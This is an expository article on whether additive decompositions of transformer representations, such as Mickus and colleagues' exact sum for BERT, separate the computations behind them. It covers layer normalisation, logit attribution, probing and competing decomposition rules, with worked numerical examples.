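# Computational disentanglement in transformers: does splitting a representation into a sum separate the computations behind it?

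## What is a transformer made of, and what does it mean to disentangle its computation?

A transformer is the type of neural network behind most current language models. It represents each piece of text as a vector, which is a list of numbers. Each part of the network computes a vector that is added to a running total for that piece of text, so the final vector is, apart from some rescaling, a sum with one term for each part.

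Computational disentanglement requires more than splitting a vector into a sum. It means separating the operations that produced the vector, so that a researcher can describe what one part does without describing all the rest. Mickus, Paperno and Constant (2022) raised the question in *How to Dissect a Muppet*. They worked out an exact sum for BERT, a language model from Google, and warned that the sum leaves the computations behind it partly entangled. Understanding their concern requires knowing roughly what the parts are and how they feed each other.

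### One token's path through the network

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer as a machine translation system. Later models change many details but keep the same outline. For example, a model that continues text might receive the prompt "The Colosseum is in". It first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words (we assume here that each word is one token), and looks up a learned vector for each token, called its embedding. The 2017 model also added a vector that encodes the token's position; many later models encode position inside the attention computation instead. The number of entries in each vector is the model's width. It is 512 in the standard 2017 model, 768 in the version of BERT that Mickus and colleagues studied, and 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta.

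From here on, each position has its own running vector, called the residual stream. We follow the stream at the last word, "in", because the model predicts the next word from it. At the start, this stream contains only the embedding of "in" and no information about the Colosseum.

Attention blocks bring that information over. An attention block consists of several attention heads, eight in the 2017 model, that work in parallel. Each head multiplies the vector at every position by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value for that position. To compute its output at "in", the head takes the dot product of the query at "in" with the key at each position and divides each result by the square root of the number of entries in the key. It then passes these scores through a softmax, a function that turns them into positive weights that add up to one. Finally, the head averages the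 values using those weights and maps the result back to the full width of the stream. If a head gives "Colosseum" a weight of 0.7 and each of the other three words 0.1, its output at "in" is mostly a transformed copy of what the stream held at "Colosseum". In models that generate text from left to right, a mask sets the weights on later positions to zero. The block's output is the sum of its heads' outputs, plus a constant vector in some models.

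An attention head mixes its inputs linearly if its attention weights are held fixed. But the head computes those weights from the contents of the stream, which earlier parts of the network have already altered.

A feed-forward block, which many papers call an MLP, works on each position separately and applies the same function everywhere. In the 2017 model that function was

FFN(x) = max(0, xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂

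where W₁ expands the vector from 512 numbers to 2,048, the maximum replaces every negative number with zero, and W₂ brings the result back down to 512. Newer models use smoother or gated functions in place of the maximum, but some bend of this kind is always there, and it has a consequence for anyone who hopes to treat inputs one at a time. Suppose two earlier parts contribute 3 and −2 to the same hidden number. Together they give max(0, 1) = 1. Taken separately they give 3 and 0, which add up to 3.

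A layer is an attention block followed by a feed-forward block. The 2017 model had six layers in the half that processed the source sentence and six in the half that produced the translation, and current models have many more. A "submodule" is an attention block, a single head or a feed-forward block. The network adds each submodule's output to the stream, so the embedding of "in" and the outputs of later submodules stay in the total unless some submodule adds a vector that cancels them.

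After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by one more matrix to get a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. If the model predicts well, "Rome" has one of the highest logits. BERT differs in that it was trained to fill in hidden words from the context on both sides, but it is made of the same submodules.

### Layer normalisation

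One more operation remains, and it causes a good deal of the trouble in what follows. Without some control, the numbers in the stream can grow very large as submodules keep adding to it. Layer normalisation rescales a vector v by its own spread:

LN(v) = g · (v − m) / s + b

Here m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the vector's components, and g and b are learned vectors, the gain and the bias, that act on each component separately. *Bug or Feature²* (2026) describes a simpler version, RMSNorm, which divides by the root mean square without subtracting the mean. Most language models released since 2023 use RMSNorm, including the Llama, Mistral, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek families.

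s depends on the whole vector. In a made-up example with a width of four, one submodule contributes a = (3, −3, 3, −3) to an otherwise empty stream. The standard deviation is 3, so normalisation (leaving out gain and bias) turns a into (1, −1, 1, −1). Another submodule then adds (4, 4, −4, −4). The total is (7, 1, −1, −7), with a standard deviation of 5, and a's share of the normalised vector falls to (0.6, −0.6, 0.6, −0.6). The next part of the network therefore receives a at 60% of its former strength, even though a hasn't changed and the second contribution is at right angles to it. RMSNorm gives the same numbers, because the mean is zero in both cases.

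Transformers usually apply this step in one of two places. Vaswani and colleagues put it after each addition, so that a submodule F turns x into LN(x + F(x)). This design is called "post-norm", and BERT uses it too. Most later large models use "pre-norm", x + F(LN(x)), which normalises only the submodule's input, and they normalise once more after the last layer (*A Survey of Transformers*, 2021). In *KiteNorm*, Trochelmann, Movahedi and colleagues (2026) attribute the change to a problem with training post-norm models. The error signal used to adjust the weights passes back through every normalisation, and they prove that a normalisation can shrink this signal when the stream's spread is large. With several modifications, however, their post-norm models predicted text better than the pre-norm models in their comparison.

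Where the normalisation is placed matters a lot for the sum. A pre-norm model leaves what *Hierarchical Residuals* (2026) calls "an uninterrupted additive path through depth", so the stream just before the final normalisation is the embedding plus every submodule's output. In a post-norm model, each later normalisation rescales every earlier contribution. We can still write the result as an exact sum, but each term is multiplied by a product of scale factors that depend on the whole stream.

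Some recent models also no longer use plain addition. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model that keeps several parallel residual streams and mixes them at every layer with matrices computed partly from the input. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) describes a stream widened to four branches, with a gate on what each submodule receives from them. In Kimi's K3 model, a submodule can draw selectively on the outputs of earlier layers, whereas a standard stream accumulates them all uniformly. Designs like DeepSeek's still produce a sum, because the mixing is linear once its matrices are fixed, but the sum's coefficients vary with the input, much as the scale factors of layer normalisation do. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) points out that most interpretability methods, which study what goes on inside trained models, assume a single stream and do not transfer directly to the newer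 designs.

### Ablation and activation patching

Researchers usually find out what a submodule does by interfering with it. In an ablation, they overwrite a component's output with zeros, or with its average over a dataset, let the rest of the model recompute, and look at how the logits change. If the logit for "Rome" collapses when one head is removed, that head contributed to the answer in some way. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, slightly prefer the average, because zero has no special meaning inside a network. Either kind of ablation can disrupt more than the computation being studied. The model's vectors also encode that the prompt is in English and that it states a fact about a place, and damage to any of this can make the model lose the answer. Ablation can also understate a head's importance, because in some models "backup heads" take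 over part of the removed head's work. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which the backup made up for about 70% of the lost effect, so the ablated head looked less than a third as important as it was.

Activation patching replaces the component's output with the value it takes on a different input. *PatchLens* (2026) explains the procedure with two prompts and three runs. The first run, on "The Eiffel Tower is in", gives "Paris", and the experimenter stores its internal vectors. The second, on "The Colosseum is in", gives "Rome". The third repeats the Colosseum prompt but swaps in the stored Eiffel Tower vector at one layer and one position. If the answer moves towards "Paris", that vector carried information that distinguishes the two landmarks. Both prompts are English sentences about a location, so the comparison doesn't detect components that deal only with those properties. The direction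 of the swap can change the result. If a behaviour needs both components A and B, patching a good value of A into a failing run restores nothing because B is still wrong, but patching a bad value of A into a working run breaks the behaviour. An ordinary patch also affects everything downstream of it. To learn which later component used the change, the experimenter has to restrict the patch to a single connection, which is called "path patching".

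### What the sum leaves out

Mickus and colleagues grouped the contributions to BERT's output into four terms: one for the input embedding, one for all the attention blocks, one for all the feed-forward blocks, and one for biases and similar offsets. They noted that the terms are not independent, since the scale factors depend on the size of earlier representations, and that the sum "does not fully disentangle computations". They left the precise definition of disentanglement to future research.

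In machine learning, "disentangled" more often describes representations, for example one in which number and tense lie along different directions. The caveat concerns the operations. An additive decomposition gives the vector that each submodule added, but not how the submodule computed that vector or which earlier outputs it used.

*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream, using about 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. It measured cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposites. Values around zero or above would be expected if each layer simply enriched the stream. In five of the seven model families studied, including Llama 3 and Gemma, neighbouring layers tended to oppose each other, with typical averages between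 −0.15 and −0.3, so each layer tended to cancel part of what the previous one had written. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show this pattern.

Suppose layer 10 adds a vector and layer 11 adds a partial reversal of it along with other content. The sum lists both contributions correctly. A reader can see that they point in opposing directions, but can't tell whether layer 11 is responding to layer 10 or would have added the same vector anyway. To find out, Patrawala and colleagues had to change the strength of one layer's contribution. The next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion. So layer 11's contribution is partly a function of layer 10's, and it makes little sense to describe it as layer 11's own addition to the representation.

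This matters because much of interpretability consists of conclusions about single parts of a model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, describes a common division of labour in which attention blocks mainly move and combine information between positions, while feed-forward blocks often transform features and retrieve facts. Some researchers assign more specific jobs to particular blocks, such as retrieving what the model has learned about Paris. Others look for circuits, subsets of components and connections that they take to be responsible for one behaviour. Each such claim assumes that what some parts of the network do can be separated from what the rest of it does.

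People who edit models rely on the same assumption. An engineer who changes the weights of one feed-forward block to correct a stored fact expects the other blocks to work as before. If later blocks adjust to the altered output, the edit may have less effect than intended, or effects elsewhere. Barez and colleagues warn that correctly locating a mechanism and testing it causally does not guarantee reliable control over the behaviour, partly because other components can compensate.

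The amount of separation needed probably depends on the claim. For an edit that corrects one fact about the Colosseum, it may be enough that the model's other behavior stays the same on a modest range of prompts. A claim that an edit has removed a dangerous capability requires the separation to hold on inputs that nobody has tried.

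## How can a transformer's representation be written as a sum of its submodules' contributions?

Mickus and colleagues built their sum on a property of layer normalisation. If a vector is a sum of parts, we can normalise each part separately, provided we divide it by the standard deviation of the whole vector rather than its own.

Suppose a stream with a width of four holds (3, 1, −1, −3), and an attention block adds (1, −1, 1, −1). The total is (4, 0, 0, −4), which has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2.83. Normalisation without gain or bias turns this into (1.41, 0, 0, −1.41). Dividing each part by the same 2.83 gives (1.06, 0.35, −0.35, −1.06) for the input and (0.35, −0.35, 0.35, −0.35) for attention, which add up to the normalised total.

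Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, called this the "distributive law" of layer normalisation. For a vector y made of parts y₁, y₂ and so on, it reads

LN(y) = b + sum over j of g · (yⱼ − m(yⱼ)) / s(y)

The mean can be split among the parts because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means, but the standard deviation s(y) depends on all the parts together, so it stays in the formula as a single number. Kobayashi and colleagues used the law to write the output of a single attention block, including the residual connection and the normalisation, as an exact sum. Mickus and colleagues extended the sum to all of BERT.

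### Through every layer

BERT normalises after every addition, so each layer contains two normalisations. Write x for the vector that enters the layer, a for the attention block's output and u for the feed-forward block's output. After the attention block, the stream is

y₁ = g₁ · (x + a − m₁) / s₁ + b₁

The feed-forward block computes u from y₁, and the second normalisation gives

y₂ = g₂ · (y₁ + u − m₂) / s₂ + b₂

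Substituting the first line into the second and multiplying out leaves four groups:

- from the input, (g₁g₂ / s₁s₂) · x
- from attention, (g₁g₂ / s₁s₂) · a
- from the feed-forward block, (g₂ / s₂) · u
- from biases and means, b₂ + (g₂ / s₂) · (b₁ − m₂) − (g₁g₂ / s₁s₂) · m₁

The input and the attention output have gone through both normalisations, but the feed-forward output has gone through only the second. The next layer takes y₂ as its x, so it multiplies all four groups by two more gains, divides them by two more scales, and adds its own a and u.

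To write the result for a whole network, number the normalisations from 1 to N, where N is twice the number of layers. Let K(k) be the product of all the gains from normalisation k to the last one, divided by the product of all the scales over the same stretch. The final representation of a token is then e = i + h + f + c, with

i = K(1) · x₀

h = sum over layers l of K(2l − 1) · aₗ

f = sum over layers l of K(2l) · uₗ

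Here x₀ is the input embedding, including its position code. The version of BERT that Mickus and colleagues studied has 12 layers, so the attention output of the first layer passes through 24 normalisations on its way to the end, and the feed-forward output of the last layer passes through one. (BERT also normalises the embeddings before the first layer, which adds one more gain and scale to the input term.)

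The term c collects the rest:

c = sum over k of [K(k + 1) · bₖ − K(k) · mₖ] + sum over l of [K(2l − 1) · βₗ + K(2l) · γₗ]

where βₗ and γₗ are the constant vectors that the attention and feed-forward blocks of layer l add to their outputs, and K(N + 1) is simply 1. Part of βₗ comes from a constant that each head adds to all its value vectors. This constant leaves the head unchanged because the attention weights add up to one, and the average of a constant is the same constant. The feed-forward block has another bias inside its non-linear function, and that one can't be pulled out. It stays in f.

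Kobayashi and colleagues subtracted each part's mean from that part, whereas Mickus and colleagues put all the mean shifts into c. Both sums are exact, so the size of the "bias" term depends partly on convention.

In the small example, the stream after the attention block is (1.41, 0, 0, −1.41). Suppose a feed-forward block then adds (0, 1.41, −1.41, 0). The standard deviation of the new total is 1.41, so normalisation gives (1, 1, −1, −1). We have now divided both the original input and the attention output by 2.83 and then by 1.41, or by 4 overall. Their terms are therefore (0.75, 0.25, −0.25, −0.75) and (0.25, −0.25, 0.25, −0.25). We have divided the feed-forward output only by 1.41, so its term is (0, 1, −1, 0). The three terms again add up to the normalised stream, (1, 1, −1, −1).

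The algebra is much shorter in a pre-norm model. The final normalisation scales every term by the same factor, so it doesn't change the terms' relative sizes.

### What the equality guarantees

The sum reproduces the model's representation exactly, for any input. When Mickus and colleagues compared the sum with BERT's actual representations, every component agreed to within 10⁻⁷. But the formula uses the scales s and attention weights observed while the model processed that input, so a different sentence gives a different K for every submodule.

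Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe a thought experiment in which a model is run once to record all its attention weights, then run again with those weights frozen at the recorded values. In the simplified models they studied, which have no feed-forward blocks and ignore normalisation, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the input tokens, because all the non-linearity is in how the attention weights are computed.

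The same is true of the sum for BERT, except that the feed-forward blocks remain non-linear. Once the scales and attention weights are fixed, the sum follows from algebra alone, so it would hold equally well for an untrained network with random parameters. It describes the run that took place but does not show what would happen if one part were removed, because the model would then compute new scales and attention weights.

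### Splitting attention into heads and positions

The attention term splits much further. A standard implementation joins the outputs of all heads into one long vector and multiplies it by a single output matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that we can cut this matrix into blocks, one per head, and that the result is the same as if each head had its own output matrix and added its result to the stream separately. Each head's output is in turn a weighted average over positions. Leaving out biases, the output of layer l's attention block at position t is therefore

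aₗ = sum over heads h and positions t′ of α(l, h, t, t′) · x(l, t′) Z(l, h)

where α is the attention weight, x(l, t′) is the stream at position t′ when it enters the layer, and Z is the product of the head's value and output matrices. For the prompt "The Colosseum is in", a head's output at "in" consists of four vectors, one from each word. BERT's 12 layers have 12 heads each, so for a sentence of 20 tokens the attention term at a single position consists of 2,880 vectors.

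In these pieces, x(l, t′) is not just the word "Colosseum" but everything the stream holds at its position by layer l, including what earlier submodules have added there. *DePass* (2025) goes further by carrying one component per input token through all the layers.

If we keep the attention weights frozen, we can also expand x(l, t′), because it is itself a sum. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, show this for a stripped-down model with one head in each of two layers. Let V₁ and V₂ be the matrices that the heads apply and U the output matrix that produces the logits. The first layer turns x into x + xV₁, and the second adds (x + xV₁)V₂. The logits are then

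xU + xV₁U + xV₂U + xV₁V₂U

Each term is a path from the input to the output. The last path goes through both heads, a combination that Elhage and colleagues call a virtual attention head. In a small two-layer model, they found that virtual heads contributed little to prediction accuracy. They expected virtual heads to matter more in larger models, which also have far more of them. BERT, for example, has 144 heads but 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers.

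The feed-forward term can't be expanded this way, because its non-linear function prevents us from splitting the output by input. Rewriting max(0, v) as v + max(0, −v) doesn't help, since the second term is still non-linear. We can split the output by neuron, because after the non-linear function, the block multiplies each of its hidden numbers (usually called neurons) by a fixed vector and adds up the results.

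Mickus and colleagues tested whether the nonlinearity in the feed-forward blocks matters in practice. Using 10,000 English sentences (almost 900,000 tokens) from the proceedings of the European Parliament, they fitted the linear map that best predicts each block's output from its input. Depending on the layer, 30 to 60% of the variance remained unexplained. They describe the feed-forward term f as the main "black box" left in their decomposition.

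### How large each term is

To compare the four terms, Mickus and colleagues needed a measure that depends on both a term's length and its direction. They chose the dot product of the term t with the total e, divided by the squared length of the total:

importance of t = ⟨t, e⟩ / ⟨e, e⟩

The dot product of a sum is the sum of the dot products, so the importances of all the terms add up to one.

After the first normalisation in our example, the total (1.41, 0, 0, −1.41) has a squared length of 4. Its dot product is 3 with the input's part and 1 with attention's part, so the shares are 0.75 and 0.25. After the feed-forward block, the shares are 0.5 for the input, 0.5 for the feed-forward block and 0 for attention. Attention's share is 0 because the new total happens to be at right angles to the attention vector, which has the same direction as before and is only somewhat shorter. A term that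 points against the total gets a negative share, and the other shares then add up to more than one. The shares are therefore not percentages in the usual sense, although it is convenient to read them that way when all of them are positive.

In BERT, the input term dominates at first and then shrinks quickly, to 0.045 at the last layer. The feed-forward term is 0.4 or more in most layers. The attention term never averages above 0.3 in a layer, barely more than the bias term. The bias term is the largest of the four at layer 11 and makes up as much as 23% of the output.

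Mickus and colleagues were surprised that attention contributed so little, given how much of the research on BERT dealt with it. They suggest this is partly because the feed-forward block comes last in each layer, so its outputs pass through fewer normalisations than attention outputs do. Their 2022 result covers one family of models. If their explanation is right, the result partly reflects BERT's post-norm design, and it would be risky to assume that today's pre-norm models look the same.

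The large bias term c is a combination of fixed vectors, and only the coefficients change from input to input. BERT has at most 50 of these vectors, while its representations have 768 dimensions. The bias term therefore pushes the representations of all words towards the same small region, which probably helps explain why BERT's vectors for unrelated words point in similar directions.

Mickus and colleagues also measured the terms' shares in two versions of BERT that others had trained further, one to recognise names and one to answer questions. In both, the input and bias terms had much smaller shares than in the original model. The attention term's share changed most. In the name-recognition model it changed mainly in layer 8 and above, whereas in the question-answering model it had already changed a lot in the first layer.

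Kobayashi and colleagues had found a small role for attention using a different measure. For each attention block, they compared the length of the vector that came from other positions with that of the vector from the token's own position. In BERT, an average of 97% of the attention weight goes to other positions. Once they counted the value vectors, the addition back to the stream and the normalisation, other positions accounted for 19%. Most of the drop comes from the addition, because the vector that bypasses the attention block is much longer than the one the block adds to it.

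Both studies find that attention adds fairly little to BERT's vectors by size. Attention can still be important, because much of a vector may be irrelevant to a given task. In Mickus and colleagues' experiments, the attention term alone identified word senses better than the feed-forward term did.

### Crediting the logits

Another way to compare terms is by their contributions to the model's predictions. A word's logit is the dot product of the final vector and that word's column in the output matrix. Because the final vector is a sum of the submodules' terms, the logit is also a sum, with one number from each submodule.

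In the small example, let the column for one candidate word be (2, 0, −1, −1). Its logit is 4, with 2.5 from the input term, 0.5 from the attention term and 1 from the feed-forward term. The attention term raises this logit even though its importance in the final vector is zero. A rival word with the column (2, 1, 0, 0) has a logit of 3, with 1.75, 0.25 and 1 from the same three terms in order. The feed-forward term adds 1 to both logits, so it doesn't affect the difference between them.

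Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a single logit has no absolute meaning. Researchers therefore often decompose the difference between two logits rather than a single logit.

Elhage and colleagues used this calculation in 2021 to study small transformers made only of attention blocks. Some heads in these models search the text for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever followed it. To see whether a head really did this, they multiplied its output by the output matrix and read off how much it added to the logit of the token that came next. They called this number the head's "logit effect". The method is now known as direct logit attribution. Ferrando and colleagues define it for any attention head or feed-forward block:

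contribution of component C to the logit of word w = (output of C at the last position) · (column of the output matrix for w)

The finer splits also apply to logits, so we can attribute part of a logit to a single neuron, or to one source position through one attention head.

The logit lens multiplies the whole residual stream at an intermediate layer by the output matrix to see what the model would predict if it stopped there. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) presents direct logit attribution as an extension of this method to individual components. Elhage and colleagues argue that the stream isn't the most basic object to study, since it is only the sum of the outputs of many heads and neurons.

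The formula above leaves out the final normalisation, which researchers handle in different ways. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026), which compares how much two groups of input tokens contribute to the next word, ignores it. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) applies it with the denominator held fixed at its observed value, as Mickus and colleagues do with their scales. It also splits each contribution into learned features with recognisable meanings, which can reveal large contributions of opposite sign behind a small total. In one example, features to do with verifying and checking contribute 3.5 logits at the final layer, but other features cancel most of this, leaving a total of 0.7.

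Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, offer a recent example with the scale included. They gave the open model Qwen3-4B twelve sentences with labels such as "foo" and "bar", where each label stood for one class of sentence, and asked it to label a thirteenth. They measured the margin, which is the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one. For this model it is

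margin = (w · x₀ + sum of w · aᵢ + sum of w · uₗ) / ρ

where aᵢ is the output of head i, w is the difference between the two labels' columns with the final gain multiplied in, and ρ is the root mean square of the final stream. The average margin was 0.68, which means that the model favoured the right label by about two to one. Attention in the last six of its 36 layers contributed 0.66, attention in the nine layers before them 0.14, and the late feed-forward blocks −0.11.

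The sum of the contributions differed from the model's own margin by 0.045 on average, and by 0.048 in a second model, SmolLM3-3B. In exact arithmetic there would be no difference. The likely cause is rounding, since the models ran with 16-bit numbers.

Gao and Gao call this decomposition "an accounting identity" and use separate interventions to test their explanation of the behaviour. An exact sum doesn't ensure that each component's share reflects its effect on the logit. *READ* (2026) notes that a contribution can receive credit for lengthening the residual stream vector even if it leaves the logit unchanged. The decomposition also assigns each part of the margin to the component that wrote it last. The heads in the middle group of layers collect the label from the examples, and later heads and feed-forward blocks use much of this information, but the middle group is credited with only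 0.14 of the 0.68.

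## Do the terms of the sum say what the model is computing?

An importance score measures how much of BERT's final vector a term makes up, but not what the term contains. To find out, Mickus and colleagues used the four terms, alone and in every combination, for three tasks: recovering a masked word, telling apart the senses of an ambiguous word, and recognising names.

### Reading BERT's terms

For the first task, they picked 15% of the word pieces in their sample of European Parliament proceedings. They masked 80% of these, swapped 10% for random word pieces and left 10% unchanged, as BERT's developers did when training it. They then tried to recover the original word pieces with BERT's own output layer, which had been trained on the full vector, and with new linear classifiers, a separate one for each combination of terms. The table gives the accuracy of both methods, averaged over five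 runs for the new classifiers.

| Terms used | BERT's own output layer | New classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 3.1% | 15.1% |
| Attention | 39.6% | 49.3% |
| Feed-forward | 1.4% | 53.8% |
| Bias | 4.4% | 9.7% |
| Attention + feed-forward | 22.2% | 55.5% |
| Feed-forward + bias | 48.8% | 53.7% |
| All four | 57.3% | 55.7% |

Always guessing "the" would be right about 6% of the time.

The usefulness of a term depends on which other terms accompany it. BERT's own output layer gets only 1.36% accuracy from the feed-forward term. A new classifier gets 53.77% from the same vectors, so they contain information that the output layer can't use without the bias term, which is nearly useless on its own. Adding the feed-forward term to the attention term lowers the output layer's accuracy from 40% to 22%, and adding the bias term as well raises it to 57%. The feed-forward blocks may shift all vectors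 in some fixed direction, and the biases may shift them back.

This matters for anyone who feeds part of the sum to a model's output layer. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), for example, adapts the logit lens to a chess-playing transformer and uses Mickus and colleagues' sum to justify the adaptation. In such readings, a poor prediction may mean only that a needed offset is missing.

The second task used SemCor, a collection of texts in which people have labelled the sense of each word. A small classifier identified the right sense 66.68% of the time from the attention term alone, 65.95% from the full vector and 64.62% from the feed-forward term. Always choosing a word's most frequent sense would be right 57% of the time. The attention term can do better than the full vector because adding the other terms can obscure the information in it. The difference is small, although it is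 several times the variation between runs. When Mickus and colleagues instead gave each word the most common sense among its five nearest neighbours, the attention term's lead over the full vector shrank to about 0.1 percentage points.

On name recognition, the attention term again scored slightly higher than the full vector, but by less than the typical variation between runs. The feed-forward term's average score rose from 30.8 to 38.7 when the term came from a copy of BERT that others had already trained to recognise names in a different dataset.

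### What a probe can establish

A probe is a classifier trained on a model's internal vectors. If a probe succeeds, the vectors contain the information in a form that this kind of classifier can extract, but the model doesn't necessarily use it. The probe that scored 53.77% received the feed-forward term by itself, but no part of BERT does, because BERT's output layer receives only the total. Showing that the model relies on the information would take an ablation or a patch.

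A successful probe also doesn't show that a submodule computed the information alone. Feed-forward blocks process one position at a time, so any information in the feed-forward term about a masked word's neighbours must have arrived through attention. The result on word senses has the same problem, because an early feed-forward block may have identified the sense and a later attention head may only have moved that information.

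*Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons* (2026) makes this dependence explicit by splitting each feed-forward neuron's input into contributions from the embeddings, earlier attention outputs and earlier neurons, then using ablation to test whether a few of these contributions are enough to determine the neuron's activation. By contrast, *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) describes the sum as a "decomposition into independent model component contributions", though these contributions are independent only in that they can be listed separately.

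### The same vector as many different sums

Any vector can be written as an exact sum, because we can pick three vectors at random and add a fourth that makes up the difference. A sum is only informative if there is a good rule for deciding what goes into each term, and several rules are in use.

*Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions* (Oh and Schuler, 2023) assigns credit to the words of the input instead of to submodules. For "The Colosseum is in", the vector at "in" becomes a sum of four vectors, one for each word, plus a bias vector. Oh and Schuler carry these vectors through every layer, holding the attention weights and the layer normalisation scales at their observed values.

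The feed-forward block is the difficult step. Mickus and colleagues avoid it by crediting the block's whole output to the block. Oh and Schuler replace each neuron's non-linear function σ with its tangent line at the value z that the neuron actually received:

σ(z) = σ′(z) · z + [σ(z) − σ′(z) · z]

The first part is proportional to z, so it can be divided among the words that contributed to z. The part in brackets goes into the bias vector. The line touches the curve at z, so the result is exact for this input.

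*Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) uses a different rule. Many recent models use the function Swish(z) = z · sigmoid(z), where the sigmoid acts as a gate between 0 and 1. Golden holds the gate at its observed value, so the output is proportional to z and there is no remainder. *DePass* leaves the neuron's output unchanged and divides it among the contributors using a softmax of their contributions.

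Suppose two words contribute 3 and −2 to a Swish neuron. The neuron receives their sum, 1, and outputs 0.731. The three rules divide this output as follows.

| Rule | First word | Second word | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tangent line (Oh and Schuler) | 2.783 | −1.855 | −0.197 |
| Frozen gate (Golden) | 2.193 | −1.462 | 0 |
| Softmax shares (*DePass*) | 0.726 | 0.005 | 0 |

Every row adds up to 0.731, but the second word's term is strongly negative in two rows and slightly positive in the third. Without the second word's contribution, the neuron would produce 2.858, so the word's real effect is −2.127, which appears nowhere in the table.

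Golden applied the frozen-gate method to models as large as Llama 3.3 70B. The resulting linear version multiplies each input token's embedding by a separate matrix and adds up the results. In the comparisons at 32-bit precision, it matched the model's output vector with an error of about one part in a million. However, each matrix depends on the whole input, and Golden notes that the matrices would be very different even for a nearby input.

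When several rules all give exact sums, an intervention can help show which is better. *DePass* compares its softmax rule with two linear rules, which also give exact sums, on factual questions put to Llama 2 7B. Removing the 10% of tokens that the softmax rule ranked highest changed the probability of the right answer by 80.8% on average, compared with 64.8% and 59.4% for the linear rules. The softmax rule therefore found influential tokens more reliably, although there was no theoretical reason to choose it.

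Oh and Schuler used their sum to study which words a small language model, OPT-125M, relies on. They subtracted one word's share from the logits and measured how much the probability of the next word fell. The words with the largest effects were mainly those that often occur together with the predicted word. Grammatical links came next, while links between mentions of the same person or thing added little. When the next word was a personal pronoun, the word with the largest effect was an earlier mention of the same person or thing only 26.6% of the time. Picking the most recent pronoun would have found such a mention 36.8% of the time.

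Perhaps the model makes little use of earlier mentions when it predicts a pronoun. But an earlier mention could also affect the prediction by changing the attention weights, and the method would not attribute that effect to the mention because it treats the weights as fixed. We can't tell from the sum alone which explanation is right.

A third way of splitting the vector doesn't look inside the network at all. Song and Zhong (2024), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, collected vectors from thousands of texts and took averages. They write the vector at position t of text c as

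h(c, t) = overall mean + position effect(t) + text effect(c) + residual(c, t)

The position effect is the average vector at that position across all texts, minus the overall mean, and the text effect is the average across all positions in one text, minus the same mean. The method works despite the feed-forward blocks because it uses only the output vectors. The residual contains whatever the averages miss, including any interaction between position and text. The sum is exact by definition, but the terms for a given vector change if the researcher averages over a different set of texts.

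In GPT-2, Song and Zhong found that the position effects trace a smooth curve in about 11 dimensions and are almost at right angles to the text effects. The pattern is weaker in Llama 2, where the position effects are much smaller. The average cosine between position and text effects there is 0.19 to 0.32, depending on the texts, compared with about 0.1 for random vectors. The residual is "not negligible" and contains information about individual words, which they leave to later work. Their sum separates two things that the vectors encode, so it is closer to representational disentanglement than to a description of the model's operations.

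### Six translation models

If the terms reflect what a model computes, they should change when the computation changes and stay similar when it doesn't. Mickus and Vázquez (2023), in *Why bother with geometry?*, tested this on six models they had trained to translate into English. Three learned from the same Russian data and differed only in the random seed. Of the other three, one learned from Slavic languages, one from Indo-European languages and one from a still wider range. They saved a copy of each model every 1,000 training steps and ran the copies on the same 19,425 Russian-English sentence pairs.

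They split the decoder's final vectors in two ways. The split by submodule had five terms, because these models have separate attention blocks for the source sentence and for the translation so far. The split by token used Oh and Schuler's tangent lines and had three terms, one each for the source sentence, the translation so far, and the biases. They recorded each term's length relative to the total and its cosine with the total. The product of these two numbers is the importance score from 2022.

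Mickus and Vázquez first compared two ways of producing a translation. In forced decoding, the model receives the correct translation word by word and only has to predict each next word. In beam search, it has to find a translation by itself. They expected the terms to differ between the two, but the average indicators rose and fell together over the course of training, with rank correlations above 0.986 in every case. This is somewhat weaker evidence than it sounds, because a correlation doesn't detect a constant gap between two series, and both series follow the same model as it learns.

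The indicators did usually change when a model's BLEU score, which measures overall translation quality by overlap with a reference translation, changed between two saved copies of the model. But the strength of this relationship varied between the three Russian models. For example, the correlation between BLEU and the cosine of the bias term in the split by submodule was 9.5% in one model and 41.3% in another.

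The relationship was often much weaker for individual sentences. Mickus and Vázquez tested this on 3,000 sentences using COMET, a quality score better suited to single sentences. This is a serious limitation, because people usually want to explain what a model did with a particular input.

The two splits also gave conflicting results for the same models. In the split by submodule, the cosine of the term for attention to the translation so far was closely related to BLEU in the first Russian model, but hardly at all in the Indo-European one. The split by token has a similar term, for everything that comes from the translation so far, but its cosine was more closely related to BLEU in the Indo-European model than in the first Russian one.

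Finally, they compared how each indicator developed throughout training, allowing for differences in speed. If the training data shaped the terms, the three Russian models should have resembled each other more than the rest. This was true for only eight of the 16 combinations of term and indicator, all eight in the split by submodule, and for none of the six in the split by token. Six models make only 15 pairs, of which three are Russian, so the test could easily have missed a moderate resemblance. Even so, Mickus and Vázquez point out that they would have rejected the idea of stable terms much more firmly if they had looked only at the split by token.

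### Are lengths and angles too crude?

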